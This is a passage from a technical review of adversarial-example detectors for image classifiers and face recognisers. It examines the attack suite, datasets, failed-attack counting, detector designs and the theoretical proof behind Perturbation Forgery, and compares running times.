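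The suite's basic gradient-based attacks (BIM, PGD, MIM, DIM and NIM) build on FGSM. BIM repeats FGSM in smaller steps, and PGD adds a random starting point.

MIM, DIM and NIM add techniques for transfer, which means misleading a model other than the one used to create the image. Attackers need transfer when they cannot access the target model and have to work on a substitute. *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (Zhao, Chu and colleagues, 2022) summarises how these attacks avoid fitting the substitute too closely. MIM keeps some momentum from earlier steps to make its updates more stable. NIM uses Nesterov momentum, a variant that estimates where the next step will land. DIM randomly transforms the image at each step so that the changes do not depend on one exact version of it.

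These techniques can make attacks much more likely to transfer between models. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), images made to mislead the classifier Inception-v3 also misled Inception-v4 36% of the time with FGSM, 47% with MIM and 74% with DIM. But the attackers in Wang and colleagues' test had direct access to the target model, so they did not need transfer. In that test, MIM, DIM and NIM mainly show whether the detector can detect variations on one kind of noise.

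An earlier paper with the same first author, *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2023), introduced a detector called SPAD. In a preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues examined how similar these variations are by training simple detectors on faces altered by one attack at a time. A detector trained on FGSM caught 99.9% of PGD images and 99.7% of DIM images, but only 49.2% of images from TIM, a transfer attack designed to survive small shifts of the picture.

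Wang, Xian and colleagues also sorted the noise from seven gradient-based attacks into seven clusters. BIM, DIM and RFGSM, a version of FGSM with a random start, shared three clusters, which they took as evidence of a common pattern. But FGSM, PGD, MIM and TIM each dominated their own cluster, so the evidence is mixed. The later suite of 19 attacks leaves out TIM, the gradient-based attack that the FGSM-trained detector was worst at detecting. SPAD did well against TIM, though, so the omission may not have made the suite much easier.

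### GAN-based attacks

A gradient-based attack computes new gradients for each image. The GAN-based attacks CDA, TTP and M3D instead train a generator network in advance, which can then alter any new image in a single pass. In an ordinary GAN, the generator competes with a discriminator that judges whether images are real or fake. These three attacks replace the discriminator with image classifiers, so the generator learns to cause misclassification.

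CDA trains a generator to alter images so that a fixed classifier becomes much less confident in the right answer than it was on the unaltered image. In its developers' tests, the alterations also worked on images and classifiers not used in training. A generator trained on comics, against a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, changed the predictions of VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, on 48% of images at a budget of 10/255. Random noise changed 24%. Generators trained against VGG-19 changed its predictions on more than 99% of images.

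TTP alters any image so that classifiers label it as one chosen class, such as fire engine. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, argue that earlier targeted attacks transferred poorly because they relied on the boundaries between classes, which differ from one classifier to another. They trained TTP's generator to give altered images similar features to real images of the chosen class. When they trained it using ResNet-50, a different classifier, DenseNet-121, labelled 82% of the altered images as the chosen class, compared with 1.4% for PGD.

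M3D, proposed by Zhao and colleagues, has the same aim but uses two classifiers that keep learning while the generator trains. The classifiers learn to disagree about altered images while still labelling natural ones correctly. The generator learns to mislead both classifiers and make them agree. Of the three, M3D is the closest to the contest between generator and discriminator in an ordinary GAN.

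All three attacks limit how much they change each pixel, and TTP and M3D also smooth the generator's output to reduce its finest patterns. CDA's developers used limits from 7/255 to 32/255, and Naseer and colleagues mostly used 16/255. Wang and colleagues' standard limit of 4/255 is much smaller, which makes the changes fainter but probably less effective.

### Diffusion-based attacks

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic pictures by removing the noise in small steps. Diff-PGD and Diff-Attack use such a model to keep altered images looking natural.

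*Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (Xue, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) introduces Diff-PGD, an attack based on PGD. Before computing each gradient, Diff-PGD adds a little noise to the image and uses a diffusion model to clean it. The attack therefore tends to find changes that still mislead the classifier after cleaning. When a purification step protected a ResNet-50 classifier, PGD images misled it 35% of the time, while the two versions of each image that Diff-PGD produces misled it 88% and 72% of the time.

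The more successful version stays within the pixel budget. The other, the cleaned image, looks more realistic but has no strict pixel limit. Wang and colleagues do not specify which version they tested.

Diff-Attack, from *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023), converts a picture into the compressed code used by the image generator Stable Diffusion, alters that code instead of the pixels, and turns it back into a picture. According to *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025), this makes the changes harder to see and more likely to transfer to other models. However, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reports that, in its benchmark, the emphasis on invisibility lowers Diff-Attack's success on other models, especially convolutional networks.

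### Where generative attacks make their changes

FGSM changes almost every colour value by the same amount, whether the pixel shows clear sky or an animal's fur. Attacks that use generator networks or diffusion models tend to concentrate their changes in detailed, eye-catching areas.

Diffusion attacks try to keep the picture realistic. A diffusion model trained on natural pictures tends to remove speckles from a smooth sky, where they stand out, but may leave them in fur, where they can pass for texture. Xue and colleagues compared the noise from PGD and Diff-PGD and found that PGD's had little to do with the content of the picture, while Diff-PGD's was smoother and followed local patterns.

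The changes also have to affect the model's decision, which depends mostly on the main object. Wang, Xian and colleagues apply this argument to faces. Face recognisers rely heavily on the eyes, nose and mouth, so a generator has to alter these detailed areas to change the result. It also has to hide the alterations, and the researchers expected this to leave small colour irregularities with soft edges.

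Papers often call these areas "high-frequency", meaning that they have many edges and fine details. High-frequency noise, however, is noise that varies sharply from one pixel to the next. Diff-PGD's noise is strongest in high-frequency areas, but it is smoother than PGD's, so it has less high-frequency content.

Not all generative attacks follow this pattern. Wang and colleagues describe CDA's noise as more global, and one of their experiments supports this. When they stopped confining their artificial training noise to fine details, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.52 on Diff-Attack but hardly changed on CDA.

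Chen, Gao and colleagues, in *AdvDiffuser*, designed a diffusion-based attack that locates the main object in an image, largely preserves it and makes most of its changes elsewhere. The attack succeeded almost every time against some of the most robust classifiers available. Wang and colleagues expect attacks to add noise mainly in salient areas, and their test suite does not include AdvDiffuser, so their results do not show whether a detector trained to look for such noise would catch it.

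### Attacks on face recognition

A face recogniser such as ArcFace converts each face into a list of numbers and compares the lists to decide whether two photographs show the same person. An attacker may want to avoid recognition or pass as someone else.

The suite's six face attacks work in different ways:

- TIP-IM uses gradients to make small changes across the face, so that the recogniser takes it for a chosen other person.
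- Adv-Makeup uses a GAN to add make-up to part of the face.
- AMT-GAN gives the face a make-up style taken from another picture.
- Adv-Sticker, Adv-Glasses and Adv-Mask cover part of the face with a patterned object.

The TIP-IM and AMT-GAN papers present their methods as privacy tools that people could use to keep face recognition systems from identifying them in their own photographs. An adversarial detector cannot distinguish this use from attempted fraud.

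Make-up attacks and ordinary gradient-based attacks leave very different traces. In Wang, Xian and colleagues' preliminary experiment, detectors trained on a gradient-based attack caught none of the Adv-Makeup images. A detector trained on Adv-Makeup caught 98.5% of them, but only about a fifth of the images from each gradient-based attack.

Wang and colleagues classify the stickers, glasses and masks as physical attacks. They report testing them on LFW, a collection of photographs from the internet, so someone must have added the objects digitally. Wang, Xian and colleagues describe the same three attacks as edits to facial attributes and say the editing traces make the attacks easier to detect.

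A physical attack also has to work under different lighting and from different angles and distances. Xue and colleagues tested this for a related attack by printing patterned patches, attaching them to objects and photographing them with a phone. Wang and colleagues' results do not show how well their detector would find a real sticker in a camera image.

### Which attacks have a pixel budget?

Wang and colleagues used a budget of 4/255 "except for the unrestricted attacks", but they do not list the exceptions. Judging by their designs, these are probably Diff-Attack, Adv-Makeup, AMT-GAN and the three patterned objects, which have no pixel budget. BIM, PGD and their variants have one, as do CDA, TTP, M3D and TIP-IM. Diff-PGD could belong to either group, depending on which of its two versions they used.

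An attack without a pixel budget can still be hard to see, since even heavy make-up can look ordinary. But these attacks have no common measure of strength, so when a detector scores better on one of them, it is hard to tell whether the reason is the attack's method or the size of its changes.

### The datasets

Wang and colleagues used two general datasets and three collections of faces.

| Dataset | Contents | Original size in pixels | Size after first resizing |
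|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 pictures in 10 classes | 32 × 32 | 32 × 32 |
| ImageNet100 | 100 classes with 1,300 pictures each | varies | 256 × 256, cropped to 224 × 224 |
| LFW | 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people | 250 × 250 | 112 × 112 |
| CelebA-HQ | 30,000 celebrity faces | 1024 × 1024 | 256 × 256 |
| Makeup | 333 faces without make-up and 302 with it | not stated | 256 × 256 |

They then resized all the images to 256 × 256 for the detector.

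ImageNet100 contains 100 of the 1,000 classes in the standard ImageNet collection. Wang and colleagues label the scores in their introductory comparison "ImageNet", but their detector's score there is its ImageNet100 score. They also do not list the 100 classes, so another team that chose its own might test on different pictures.

CelebA-HQ consists of photographs from an older collection, CelebA, that were sharpened and enlarged with a GAN. Its supposedly natural images may therefore already contain traces of a generator. This could make AMT-GAN images harder to detect, because signs of a GAN would not always indicate an attack.

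The Makeup dataset's small size limits the precision of AUROC scores measured on it. If a test used each of the 333 faces without make-up once as a natural image and once as an adversarial one, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.98 would be about 0.0055 by Hanley and McNeil's formula. With 1,000 images of each kind, it would be about 0.0032.

### How Wang and colleagues made the adversarial images

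Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the target model for most attacks on ImageNet100, WideResNet-28 for CIFAR-10 and ArcFace for faces. Each gradient-based attack on ImageNet100 supplied 1,000 adversarial images, and every comparison used equal numbers of natural and adversarial images.

The iterative attacks ran for ten steps of 2/255 within a total budget of 4/255. The number of steps can affect how easy an attack is to detect. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested their detector, LID, on two versions of BIM. One stopped as soon as the classifier made a mistake, and the other always ran for 50 steps. On CIFAR-10, LID's AUROC was 0.825 for the first version and 0.998 for the second. An attack that continues after it has succeeded may therefore be much easier to detect, so a detector's score on BIM is hard to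 interpret without knowing when the attack stopped.

For the generative attacks, Wang and colleagues used the original developers' code. Their CDA images came from a single generator that its developers had trained against ResNet-152. For TTP, they used generators for eight target labels: grey owl, goose, French bulldog, hippopotamus, cannon, fire engine, parachute and snowmobile. They made 1,000 images for each label and randomly selected 125 of them, for a total of 1,000 across the eight labels. They used the same settings for M3D.

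Images from the same generator are likely to share patterns, so a detector that misses some images with the "goose" label may miss many of the others with that label. The standard error of the AUROC accounts for the choice of images but not the choice of generators. The TTP score is therefore less reliable for new target labels than one would expect from 1,000 images.

### Gaps in coverage

The table shows the combinations for which Wang and colleagues report scores. "Adaptive" in the table is their label for AutoAttack, BPDA+EOT and Minimum-Margin. They also tested three gradient-based attacks outside the main suite of 19, namely RFGSM, VNIM and SNIM.

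| Attack family | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet100 | LFW | CelebA-HQ | Makeup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | BIM, PGD, MIM, DIM, NIM and three additions | BIM, PGD, MIM, DIM, NIM and three additions | TIP-IM | none | none |
| "Adaptive" | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, BPDA+EOT, Minimum-Margin | none | none | none |
| GAN-based | none | CDA, TTP, M3D | none | AMT-GAN | Adv-Makeup |
| Diffusion-based | none | Diff-Attack, Diff-PGD | none | none | none |
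| Physical | none | none | stickers, glasses, masks | none | none |

Only ImageNet100 has attacks from all three main families. Wang and colleagues say they used CIFAR-10 for generative attacks as well, but they report no CIFAR-10 scores for those attacks.

The suite lacks diffusion-based attacks on faces, although such attacks exist. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes two attacks on face recognition that extend Diff-Attack's approach. One redraws part of the face and the other transfers make-up. Chen and colleagues used AdvDiffuser to generate new faces that misled a gender classifier 99% of the time.

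Each face attack appears on only one dataset, so we also can't separate the effect of the attack from that of the pictures. If a detector scores higher on Adv-Makeup than on AMT-GAN, the reason could be the kind of make-up or the difference between the Makeup and CelebA-HQ datasets. The dataset can matter a great deal. In Wang, Xian and colleagues' results, SPAD's AUROC against TIP-IM was 1.00 on LFW but 0.917 on CelebA-HQ.

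#### Conflicting dataset names

The table may list the wrong datasets for the face attacks, because the 2023 and 2025 papers name different ones. Wang, Xian and colleagues report testing the stickers, glasses and masks on VGGFace2, another face dataset, and Adv-Makeup on CelebA-HQ. Wang and colleagues name LFW and Makeup instead.

Yet the older detectors' scores are the same in both papers. LID's AUROC scores on the three patterned objects are 51.0%, 64.7% and 53.2% in the 2023 paper, and 0.5103, 0.6472 and 0.5319 in the later one. SPAD's scores on the objects also match after rounding, as do the scores of all four older detectors on Adv-Makeup. With ten matching scores, it is very likely that the tests used the same photographs.

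Wang and colleagues most likely reused the earlier results. If so, one paper may have named the wrong datasets, or the later paper may compare its new detector's scores on one set of faces with older detectors' scores on another. If the pictures differed, the scores would not be directly comparable.

### Should failed attacks count?

An attack can alter an image without misleading the target model. Such images are not adversarial by the usual definition, but many tests include them.

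The face tests in the 2023 paper are an extreme case, because nearly all the images SPAD had to detect from seven gradient-based attacks probably failed to mislead ArcFace, the target model. Wang, Xian and colleagues measured how often these attacks misled ArcFace. Even DIM, the most successful, worked less than 2% of the time at a budget of 5/255, compared with more than 80% at 10/255. They still chose 5/255 for the detection tests, where they used smaller steps that they said might slightly improve the attacks.

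There are reasons to include failed attacks in the test. Smaller changes are usually harder to detect, so the lower budget makes the test more demanding in one respect. An operator may also want to know that someone has attempted an attack, and an image that fails to fool one recogniser may fool another. But if the goal is to prevent misclassification, missing a failed attack does no harm and should not lower the detector's score.

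The effect on AUROC is easy to calculate. If a share f of the attacked images failed, then:

AUROC (all) = (1 − f) · AUROC (successful) + f · AUROC (failed)

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.99 on successful attacks and 0.70 on failed ones. If 30% of the attacks failed, its overall AUROC is 0.903. Leaving out the failed attacks raises it to 0.99 without any change to the detector.

Counting failed attacks can also favour one type of detector over another. SPAD and Perturbation Forgery look for noise in the image, which is present whether or not the attack works. LID looks for unusual activations in the target model, so it may have little to detect if an attack hardly affects the model's response. This may partly explain why LID's AUROC was only 0.525 for PGD on CelebA-HQ in the 2023 tests, although much higher scores were reported in its original paper for most attacks on other datasets.

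Wang and colleagues do not report attack success rates for the images in the 2025 test. Most BIM and PGD attacks on ImageNet100 probably succeeded, because a ten-step attack at 4/255 easily fools an undefended ResNet-50. Success is less certain for CDA, TTP and M3D, which their developers designed and tested mainly with larger perturbation budgets. Attacks on ArcFace at 4/255 may also have failed often, given the earlier results at 5/255.

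### Should harmlessly noisy images count as natural?

A photograph taken in poor light can contain a lot of random noise. The noise does not usually mislead a classifier, so a good detector should not flag the photograph as adversarial. A test with only clean natural images cannot show whether a detector wrongly flags noisy ones.

For their 2018 test of the LID detector, Ma and colleagues began with images that the classifier labelled correctly. They made two copies of each, one adversarial and one with random noise of the same overall strength. For an attack that changes only selected pixels, they made the noisy copy by setting the same number of random pixels to the minimum or maximum value. The final test had equal numbers of normal, noisy and adversarial images. Following earlier researchers, they required the detector to treat both normal and noisy images as harmless, reasoning that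 classifiers should tolerate random noise and detectors should not mistake it for an attack.

The choice of harmless images in a test can greatly affect a detector's AUROC. For example, a detector that only measures noise might separate adversarial images perfectly from clean ones, with an AUROC of 1, but do no better than chance against equally noisy harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.5. Making half of the harmless images noisy would therefore lower its overall AUROC from 1 to 0.75.

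The question is especially important for detectors trained on artificial noise. To train SPAD, Wang, Xian and colleagues added random noise to real faces and labelled the resulting images as adversarial. Perturbation Forgery draws its noise from many random variations on the distribution of FGSM noise. It does not calculate the noise for each image, so a classifier would probably still label most of the noisy images correctly. Both methods therefore teach the detector to flag some images that Ma and colleagues would count as false alarms.

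The detectors may still tolerate ordinary camera noise, because the natural photographs in their training data contain some of it. Neither paper reports a test with noise added to the natural images, so their AUROC scores do not show whether the detectors tolerate it.

Diff-Attack encodes the whole image into Stable Diffusion's compressed representation and decodes it again, which can slightly alter the image even without an attack. A detector might recognise these side effects rather than the changes that mislead the classifier. Researchers could check this by encoding and decoding natural images without attacking them, then including the results among the harmless images. If the detector flagged these too, its score on Diff-Attack would partly reflect how well it recognises Stable Diffusion's processing.

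## How can a detector be built without the attacks it will face?

To catch unseen attacks, researchers need a substitute for the missing attack images. SPAD and Perturbation Forgery add artificial noise to natural images to make pseudo-adversarial ones. EPS-AD uses a diffusion model of natural images and measures how far a new image departs from them.

All three detectors still draw on knowledge of existing attacks. SPAD's training includes no attack images, but its designers modelled the noise on known attacks. Perturbation Forgery starts from 1,000 samples of FGSM noise, and one part of EPS-AD learns from 20,000 FGSM images. Wang and colleagues also argue mathematically that Perturbation Forgery should work on any attack, but their proof does not establish this. Perturbation Forgery's clearest practical advantage over EPS-AD is that it takes about an eightieth of the time per image.

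### Older detectors tied to the target model

LID, the detector of Ma and colleagues, estimates how many dimensions the data around an image seem to have. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle takes in four times as many points, while in a solid, doubling the radius of a ball takes in eight times as many. Natural images tend to lie near surfaces with few dimensions, but an attack can push an image in any direction, which tends to raise the estimate. If r₁ to r_k are the distances from an image to its k nearest natural neighbours, the estimate is:

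LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹

The detector calculates this at every layer of the target model, using the activations of a batch of 100 natural images for comparison. A simple classifier then combines the estimates into one score. Training the classifier requires adversarial images from a particular attack, so LID depends on both the target model and a known attack.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *LiBRe*, removed the need for attack images but not the tie to the target model. They turn its last few layers into 20 slightly different versions and measure how much the versions disagree about an image. If z_t is the list of features from version t and z̄ is the average over all T versions, the score is:

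U(x) = (1/(T − 1)) Σₜ ‖z_t − z̄‖²

To make this score respond to attacks, Deng and colleagues add uniform random noise to training images and train the versions to disagree about the noisy ones. In a similar network, this step raised AUROC on FGSM from 0.029 to 0.990. They argue that uniform noise covers all adversarial examples. The noise could take any pattern within the attack budget, but a random draw will almost never mislead a classifier.

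### SPAD: artificial noise on real faces

During training, Wang, Xian and colleagues add SPAD's artificial noise to half of the real faces and leave the other half unchanged. The noise comes in three patterns:

- Point-wise noise changes each pixel at random, independently of its neighbours.
- Block-wise noise gives the same random change to a whole neighbourhood of pixels.
- Colour patches put small areas of gradually changing colour on the eyes, nose and mouth.

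The first two patterns imitate gradient-based attacks. For each image, the program picks one or adds both, then limits the total change to 5/255. The patterns complement each other. A detector trained only on point-wise noise had an AUROC of 0.996 on FGSM but 0.645 on TIM, while one trained only on block-wise noise had 0.814 on FGSM and 0.989 on TIM.

The colour patches imitate the soft-edged irregularities that the researchers expected GAN-based attacks to leave. The program locates the eyes, nose and mouth from facial landmarks. It then applies the Sobel operator, which measures how sharply brightness changes from one pixel to the next, and keeps the pixels where the change is strong. It places patches on a random 1.6% to 4% of those pixels. Each patch is 2 to 25 pixels wide on a photograph 1,024 pixels across, so the largest are about six pixels wide after the image is shrunk to 256 pixels.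 The patches can change a colour value by 10 to 70 steps out of 255, far more than the other two patterns.

#### Taking the maximum over regions

Averaging can hide small irregularities. SPAD's network divides the face into a 7 by 7 grid and scores each region. An ordinary network of this type would average over the regions, but SPAD takes the maximum. Suppose one region scores 5, which strongly suggests an attack, and the other 48 score −1. The average is −0.88, so a network that averages would let the image through, but SPAD would flag it because the maximum is 5.

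The disadvantage is that any of the 49 regions can cause a false alarm. If each region did so independently for 0.1% of real faces, the detector would flag 4.8% of them. Training reduces this problem by penalising the network whenever the highest-scoring region of a real face scores too high.

#### Tightening the boundary around real faces

A network trained on artificial noise may learn a boundary that lies close to that noise and far from real faces. An unfamiliar attack could then fall in the gap and pass as real. To narrow the gap, Wang, Xian and colleagues fit a normal distribution to the network's features for real faces and sample points from its unlikely outer regions:

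V = { v : N(v; μ, Σ) < c }

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features, N(v; μ, Σ) is the probability density at point v, and c is a small threshold. These "virtual outliers" exist only as lists of features and correspond to no actual picture. A second training objective separates them from the features of real faces, with a weight of 0.1:

L = L_classification + 0.1 · L_uncertainty

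This added at most 1.5 percentage points of AUROC on the six attacks the researchers checked. The artificial noise matters much more.

SPAD meets the strictest definition of "unseen" because its training includes no attack images or noise taken from them. But its designers studied existing attacks before choosing the patterns, and an attack with a very different pattern would be a harder test. The colour patches rely on facial landmarks, so the researchers used only the point-wise and block-wise noise for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

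### EPS-AD: distance from natural images

EPS-AD relies on the gradient of the log density, ∇ₓ log p(x), where p(x) is the probability density of natural images. This gradient gives the direction in which to change an image to make it more typical. Researchers call it the "score", but this report calls it the "density gradient" because a detector's output is also called a score.

If a pixel value follows a normal distribution with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 10, the gradient of the log density at x is −(x − 120)/100. At 120 it is zero, and at 130 it is −0.1, which points back towards the mean. For an image, the gradient has one entry for each colour value.

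Nobody knows the true density of natural images, but a diffusion model estimates its gradient at different levels of added noise, and uses those estimates to turn noise into pictures. Zhang and colleagues found that the gradient at a single noise level was unreliable, because the values for natural and adversarial images overlapped heavily. They therefore average over many levels and call the result the expected perturbation score, or EPS:

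S(x) = E_{t∼U(0,T)} [ ∇ₓ log p_t(x) ]

Here p_t is the distribution of natural images after t steps of added noise. EPS-AD uses the first 20 of the diffusion process's 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and the first 50 on ImageNet. For each of these steps, it adds the corresponding amount of noise to the image and runs the diffusion model on the noisy copy to get an estimate. It then averages the estimates.

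#### Why the average should reveal an attack

Zhang and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which natural images follow a normal distribution with variance σₓ². Adding a perturbation η to an image then shifts the average value of S by:

−E_t [ η / (γ_t² σₓ² + σ_t²) ]

In this formula, γ_t is the share of the original image that remains at step t, and σ_t is the strength of the added noise. They conclude that using too many steps makes the shift smaller and using only one makes the result unstable. In their ImageNet tests, AUROC was highest at 50 steps and slightly lower at 100.

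The formula does not depend on whether η misleads a classifier, so a harmless pattern with the same values would produce the same shift. The theory therefore supports EPS-AD as a detector of altered images, but does not show that it can tell an attack from harmless noise.

#### Measuring the distance

The next step compares S for the test image with S for a reference set of natural images. Zhang and colleagues' published code uses 500 of them. The measure is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of data based on a similarity function k, called a kernel. For n reference images xᵢ and a test image y, it is:

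MMD² = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ k(S(xᵢ), S(xⱼ)) − (2/n) Σᵢ k(S(xᵢ), S(y)) + k(S(y), S(y))

The first term is the average similarity among the reference images, so it is the same for every test image. The last term compares the test image with itself, which always gives 1 for the kernels used here. Only the middle term varies, so an image's score depends on its average similarity to the reference images. Suppose the reference images have an average similarity of 0.8 to each other. A test image with the same average similarity to them scores 0.8 − 1.6 + 1 = 0.2. One with an average similarity of 0.3 scores 0.8 − 0.6 + 1 = 1.2, which is more suspicious.

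A simple kernel is exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²), which falls from 1 towards 0 as a and b move apart. Zhang and colleagues use a more flexible kernel that includes a small neural network. They train this kernel on 10,000 natural images and 20,000 adversarial ones, half from FGSM and half from its ℓ2 version. The budget for these attacks is 1/255, a quarter of the usual test level. EPS-AD therefore learns partly from attack images, although it is described as a model of natural images.

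Zhang and colleagues also tested a variant, EPS-N, that uses only the length of S(x) and needs no kernel. On ImageNet, its AUROC on BIM with an ℓ2 limit was 0.717, compared with 1.000 for the full method. They attribute the gap to the direction of S(x), which EPS-N ignores. Training the kernel on FGSM images may also have helped the full method, and this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

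### Perturbation Forgery: variations on FGSM noise

Wang and colleagues begin by measuring the noise that FGSM adds to each training image, ηₖ = FGSM(xₖ) − xₖ. They write each noise pattern as a list of numbers zₖ and fit a multivariate normal distribution to N such lists:

μ̂ = (1/N) Σₖ zₖ  and  Σ̂ = (1/N) Σₖ (zₖ − μ̂)(zₖ − μ̂)ᵀ

The mean μ̂ is the average noise pattern, and the covariance Σ̂ describes how the values vary together. For a 256 by 256 colour image, each noise pattern would have 196,608 numbers and the covariance matrix nearly 39 billion. Storing the matrix would take about 155 gigabytes at standard precision, too much for one graphics card. Wang and colleagues therefore model noise in tiles of 32 by 32 pixels and join several tiles to cover a larger image.

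#### Changing the distribution

Sampling from the fitted distribution alone would produce only noise that resembles FGSM's. On CIFAR-10, where each image is exactly one tile, 1,000 samples can vary in at most 999 of the tile's 3,072 dimensions. For each training batch i, Wang and colleagues therefore change both the mean and the covariance:

μ̂ᵢ = μ̂ + αᵢmᵢ  and  Σ̂ᵢ = Σ̂ + βᵢVᵢ

The vector mᵢ and the matrix Vᵢ contain random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The program draws αᵢ between −3 and 3, and βᵢ between 0 and 0.005. These settings probably assume pixel values from 0 to 255, since a shift of 3 would exceed the whole range on a scale from 0 to 1. With αᵢ = 2, the average pattern typically moves by about two steps at each value, compared with the four steps FGSM adds.

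A covariance matrix must be symmetric and cannot imply a negative variance, but the covariance formula adds a random matrix, which can break both rules. An implementation could make the result symmetric and remove any negative variances before sampling.

The published description of the sampling is also inconsistent. The equation keeps a noise sample z only if its density p(z) is below a threshold, which selects low-likelihood samples, but according to the text, the threshold excludes them.

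#### Confining the noise

The sampled noise covers the whole image, as FGSM noise does. To imitate generative attacks, the program limits it to selected pixels with a mask:

Mask(x) = (Salient(x) ∪ GradCAM(x)) ∩ Sobel(x)

Salient(x) marks the objects that a separate network identifies as standing out. GradCAM(x) marks the areas that most influence a classifier's decision. The mask includes a pixel if at least one of these maps marks it and the Sobel operator finds a strong edge there. An animal's fur may pass both tests, while the sky behind it probably passes neither. Removing either Salient(x) or GradCAM(x) made little difference, but the edge requirement was essential for detecting most generative attacks.

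The pseudo-adversarial image is then:

x̂ = x + η̂ ⊗ Mask(x)

Here η̂ is the sampled noise and ⊗ means multiplying pixel by pixel, so the noise disappears wherever the mask is zero.

#### The training loop

After fitting the FGSM noise once, the program repeats these steps for each batch of natural images:

1. Draw a new mean and covariance for the noise.
2. For half of the images, calculate a mask, sample some noise, add the masked noise and label the result adversarial.
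3. Leave the other half unchanged and label them natural.
4. Update the detector to reduce its classification error on the whole batch.

The detector is XceptionNet, a standard image classifier that SPAD also uses. It trains for ten passes through the data, and after that it does not need the masks, FGSM or the target model.

### Does the "open covering" argument explain the results?

Wang and colleagues justify their method with a geometric argument. They treat each attack as a distribution of noise patterns and call two distributions "proximal" if the distance between them is below some limit. They argue that the noise from every attack lies in a ball around FGSM noise. They repeatedly vary the FGSM distribution, aiming to build an "open covering", a collection of regions that together contain all the attacks. A detector that separates this covering from natural images should then catch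 any attack.

The published proof does not support that conclusion. The objections here come from analyzing the proof, not from an experiment or a published critique.

#### Natural images are just as close

The proof uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that noise patterns have to move to turn one distribution into another. For two attacks with noise distributions Q₁ and Q₂, it states:

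W₁(Q₁, Q₂) ≤ W₁(Q₁, 0) + W₁(Q₂, 0) ≤ 2ε

The 0 stands for no noise. Neither attack changes any pixel value by more than ε, so each is within ε of zero noise, and the two can be at most 2ε apart. A natural image has zero noise, so the proof also places natural images within ε of every attack, which is half the limit it gives for the distance between two attacks.

Suppose one attack always adds 4 to a single pixel value and another always subtracts 4. The attacks are 8 apart, and zero noise, which leaves a natural image unchanged, is 4 from each. Any ball centered on the first attack that includes the second therefore also includes zero noise, so a detector that flagged everything in the ball would flag every natural image. The same bound applies to harmless random noise, because the proof uses only the size of the changes.

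The proof has a second part, about normal distributions with equal variance in every direction. For d values per image, it uses this formula:

W₂² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + d(σ₁ − σ₂)²

This shows that noise distributions with similar means and spreads are close together, but not that real attacks have similar means and spreads.

#### What could make separation possible

A detector can separate attacks from natural images even when the distance between them is small, because it can combine evidence from many pixels. Suppose each of the 150,528 colour values in an image differs from what its neighbours would predict by a random amount with a standard deviation of 8 steps. An attack that adds or subtracts 4 steps at random raises the variance from 64 to 80. With that many independent values, the standard error of the measured variance is only about 0.23, so the increase of 16 is almost 70 standard errors.

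Real images are much harder than this example, because some are naturally grainier than others and neighbouring pixels are not independent. But the example shows why the distance between noise distributions is a poor guide to whether a detector can distinguish them. A better guide may be whether a new attack disturbs the same regularities in natural images as the training noise did.

#### Gaps in the covering

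The existence of an open covering is also a weak result, because a single large enough ball covers any set of distributions. Wang and colleagues would need to show that their particular variations on FGSM noise come close to every attack while staying distinct from natural images, and their proof establishes neither.

They also assume that adversarial noise follows a normal distribution, because natural and adversarial images supposedly both do. Even if both did, the difference between two related normal variables need not be normal. For example, randomly flipping the sign of a mean-zero normal variable half the time gives another normal variable, but the difference between the two is exactly zero half the time. FGSM noise is not normal at a single pixel, where it is usually either +ε or −ε. This problem does not affect the 2ε bound, which depends only on the budget, but it weakens the theoretical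 case for generating noise from a normal distribution.

The bound does not cover attacks without a pixel budget, which include make-up, stickers and probably Diff-Attack. Setting ε to the full range of pixel values would cover them, but the bound would then apply to any two images. The bound therefore does not explain the detector's AUROC of over 0.99 on stickers.

The proof does not cover the masks either. Masking removes most of the noise, which brings a pseudo-adversarial image closer to the natural original, measured by total change across the picture. Yet masking made most generative attacks detectable. The shape and position of the noise seem to matter more here than its overall distance from FGSM noise.

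#### The empirical defence

Wang and colleagues describe their method as heuristic and defend the argument empirically. They say that their high scores on unseen gradient-based attacks validate the assumption that the noise distributions are close. They also show two-dimensional t-SNE plots in which the generated noise surrounds the noise from unseen attacks. The t-SNE technique tries to keep similar points together but can distort distances and gaps, so the plots can illustrate an overlap without proving that the generated noise covers every attack.

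Some experiments show that the details of the noise distribution matter little. On CIFAR-10, replacing the normal distribution with a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which describes directions on a sphere, changed AUROC by at most 0.0024. Wang and colleagues also report that the ranges used to vary the mean and covariance had little effect on detecting PGD. They take this as a sign that the covering forms reliably. The network may instead learn to detect many kinds of fine noise that natural images lack, without needing a covering. Either explanation would lead to high scores on attacks with such noise, so these results don't show which is correct.

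### Running times

Wang and colleagues timed five detectors on 100 images from ImageNet100. Zhang and colleagues had earlier timed three of the same detectors on ImageNet, and the last column shows their times per image multiplied by 100.

| Detector | Main work for each image | Wang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | compare activations with those of natural images | 1.80 s | 2.0 s |
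| LiBRe | run several versions of the last layers | 2.56 s | 2.9 s |
| SPAD | run one classifier | 4.56 s | not tested |
| Perturbation Forgery | run one classifier | 4.85 s | not tested |
| EPS-AD | run a diffusion model at 50 noise levels | 396.81 s | 236.9 s |

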